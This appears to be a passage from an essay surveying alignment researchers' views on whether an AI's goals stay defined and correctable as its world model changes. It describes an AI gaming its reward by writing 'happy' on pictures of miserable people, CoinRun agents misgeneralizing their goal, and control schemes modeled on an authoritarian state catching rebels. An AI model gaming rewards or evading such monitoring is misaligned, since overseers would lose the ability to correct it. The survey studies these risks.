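In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also focus on the goals an AI will have once it has modified itself for so long that they hardly change any more. They acknowledge that human values change in untidy ways. For example, someone who has driven to the same supermarket a hundred times may grow fond of the route and miss it after moving to another city. An AI would be untidy in its own way, which worries them because it makes the AI's final preferences so hard to predict,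 not because they consider untidiness dangerous in itself.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment carries over further than capabilities do. It traces part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side expects an AI to have. Supervision makes a high $d$ possible, so this fits the guess that optimists are counting on correction. The review's own conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

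### Trusting a later self

The pessimism in embedded agency research depends little on continuity, because the Löbian obstacle arises even for an agent whose goal is always defined. One exception is Demski and Garrabrant's worry about a learner whose actions on Monday work against its actions on Tuesday. Someone who cares only about how the agent ends up could accept some of this conflict as part of learning, as long as the agent did nothing on Monday that it couldn't undo. The conflict usually just wastes effort, which is a much smaller worry than an AI that ends up with the wrong goal.

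Soares counts the work of Garrabrant and Kosoy among the few attempts to address the hard part of the problem. He expected research of this kind, at the pace of the previous decade, to take a century to produce an understanding of minds good enough to align them. He thought fifty people might do much better than the three to six then working on it. His pessimism here comes from how little anyone understands minds, and letting an agent be incoherent for an hour wouldn't improve that understanding.

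He also calls alignment a normal scientific problem rather than an extraordinarily difficult one, and says hardly anyone is trying to solve it. So even his estimate of $p$ depends partly on what researchers choose to do.

### Changing the goal together with the model

Armstrong comes closest to making the continuity assumption. In an email that Soares quotes, he writes that when an AI moves to a different model of the world, he wants the move to update its reward function "at the same time". By then he had left Oxford for Aligned AI, a company that worked on carrying values over from one context to another. In *We're Aligned AI AMA*, he quotes the company's view that solving this problem is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment".

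Armstrong illustrates the danger of a delay in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). An AI gets rewards for pictures of smiling people, which all have the word "happy" written on them. Pictures of people who aren't smiling have the word "sad". At first it makes no difference whether the AI's goal refers to the faces or to the words. Then the AI learns to change the words, and can earn its reward by writing "happy" on a picture of someone miserable.

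In this example, the AI's goal is out of date but never undefined, and it becomes dangerous as soon as the AI can exploit the difference between faces and words. If the designers could stop the AI from acting until its goal was up to date, the delay would do no harm, and Armstrong would have much less reason to insist that the two change together. But he also expects superintelligence to follow soon after the first AI with general, human-like abilities, perhaps too soon for anyone to add alignment later. If he is right, designers may not be able to hold an AI back for long enough. His pessimism therefore depends much more than Soares's on what happens during a shift, and the guess about pessimists fits him poorly.

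Armstrong also wants an AI's goal to change in a way that would look, in hindsight, like a Bayesian agent learning more about values it had all along. He contrasts this with the usual approach to corrigibility, including his own work on utility indifference, which he describes as tearing out one utility function and putting in another. His demand for consistency over time is stricter than anything Soares asks for, but it still allows a pause. An agent that learned nothing about its values for an hour and then learned a great deal could still look perfectly Bayesian afterwards.

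Even if gaps were harmless, Armstrong would still have the problem of choosing the right reading of the goal. In the interview he describes CoinRun, a simple platform game in which agents learned to reach a coin that was always at the far right. When the coin was somewhere else, they ignored it and still went right. Making gaps safer would not have prevented this, because the agents always had a goal they could pursue.

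### Continuity as a source of hope

For shard theorists, continuity is mainly a reason for optimism. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, relies on an AI constantly using its concept of diamond until it can protect its own values. If the AI stopped using the concept for long, another might replace it. So if unbroken continuity is unattainable, Turner has less reason for optimism, while Soares's pessimism is unaffected.

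Turner's argument, however, doesn't strictly require continuity. In his replies to Soares's objections, on the page for *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, he says that an AI will probably go on to make lots of diamonds if it strongly desires them when it reconciles its conflicting motives. This condition concerns only that moment, so his argument would work just as well if the desire had lapsed earlier and the trainers had restored it by then.

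Two participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether humans are a reassuring example. One asked whether people would stop having children as they became more intelligent, just because evolution also gave them other desires, such as curiosity. The other answered that people with more education and income do tend to have fewer children, and that many spend their money on other things, keep pets instead or have sex with contraception. The first replied that almost nobody in rich countries is giving up pregnancy for the sake of education. That is true, but a population can still shrink greatly without any identifiable moment at which the desire for children breaks. If each generation were 80% as large as the one before, the population after ten generations would be 11% of its original size, even though most people in every generation might still want and have children.

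People who fear this kind of slow drift would be just as worried if gaps were harmless, because a drifting agent always has a defined goal. Their worry depends on whether correction keeps working, and it failed in one version of Clymer and colleagues' toy model of gradient descent.

The same researchers' reasons for optimism also concern correction. They imagine an authoritarian country whose citizens start out loving the government but turn into rebels about once a decade. The government spends a tenth of the country's income on finding rebels, using brain scanners at people's front doors and staged uprisings that tempt them to reveal themselves. Clymer and colleagues think such a country might well stay loyal, since many religions and ideologies have lasted with far weaker methods. The comparison gives less reason for optimism if the rebels are more intelligent than the people running the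 scanners.

### Useful work without lasting alignment

Designers could also try to get useful work from an AI whose good behavior wouldn't survive much reflection. *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* calls this approach probably more promising than building an AI whose good behavior survives any amount of reflection, though its author is quite unsure. If an AI will keep its values however much it reflects, its designers can't change those values later, so they have to get them exactly right at the start. They could instead try to make it accept correction however much it reflects, but the author expects this to need a precise and fragile arrangement of preferences. An AI that behaves well only under limited reflection leaves its designers more room for mistakes.

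The drawback is that the designers have to stop the AI from having "forbidden thoughts" that would turn it against them. The post therefore describes the approach as partly alignment and partly control. As an example of what reflection might do, the author imagines giving GPT-4 a thousand cases in which being helpful, harmless and honest conflict, and making it think until it has a consistent set of values. The author expects the result to surprise people and be badly misaligned.

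An AI that rarely reflected might still be very useful. The post points out that cheap human-level intelligence would greatly speed up research, and that humans are bad at questioning their main priorities. People can spend years on projects that no longer serve any purpose, though they are much better at dropping small plans. The author describes fumbling for a light switch on the way to get a snack, then giving up and fetching a phone to use as a flashlight. If AI systems are similar to humans in this way, designers might need only a limited ability to read their thoughts.

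The post's argument that good planning leads to dangerous reflection also has four steps, all of which must be right. If each had an independent 80% chance of being right, the whole argument would have a 41% chance. The author doesn't know whether the comparison with humans would hold for an AI much more intelligent than humans.

Preventing reflection reduces $n$ in the formula. With the numbers in the first row of the table, an agent has a 49% chance of getting through ten shifts without disaster but an 87% chance of getting through two. Designers could also reduce $n$ by retiring an AI before it has rethought its concepts many times, even if they did not know how to make any single shift safer.

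Some researchers now think that existing methods are most of the way to being good enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If all of the risk came from ten equally dangerous shifts, the risk of each would have dropped from about 6% to about 0.7%. Safer gaps, better endings or more reliable correction could each explain the drop, and the overall estimate doesn't show how much each contributed.

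### Hopes that need neither gradual change nor correction

Wentworth's research doesn't fit the guess about optimists. He hopes to find concepts that any good model of the same environment must contain. Soares describes this as an attempt to identify an AI's concepts in a way that survives changes in its ontology. If it worked, designers could find the concept "diamond" in an AI's new model even if the whole model had changed overnight, without waiting for the AI to make a mistake. Soares doubts that the research will succeed but thinks success would solve a large part of the problem.

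Armstrong is hopeful for a different reason: a wide range of goals may be good enough. He tells AXRP that nobody knows the ideal balance between liberty and freedom from pain, but a vast range of balances would produce very good worlds. An agent that can't tell which reading of its goal is correct could therefore aim for a mixture of them. One way is to add up the logarithms of the scores each reading gives.

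Suppose the robot has ten hours to divide between two readings of its goal. An hour's work earns one point under the first reading or two under the second. If the robot maximizes the total points, it will spend all ten hours on the second. If it maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the two scores, it will spend five hours on each, because each extra hour on a reading adds less than the last.

Armstrong calls this a placeholder, and it fails when the readings are directly opposed. An agent that wants both paperclips and human happiness can have plenty of each, but no mixture scores well on both readings if one assigns value to happiness and the other to suffering.
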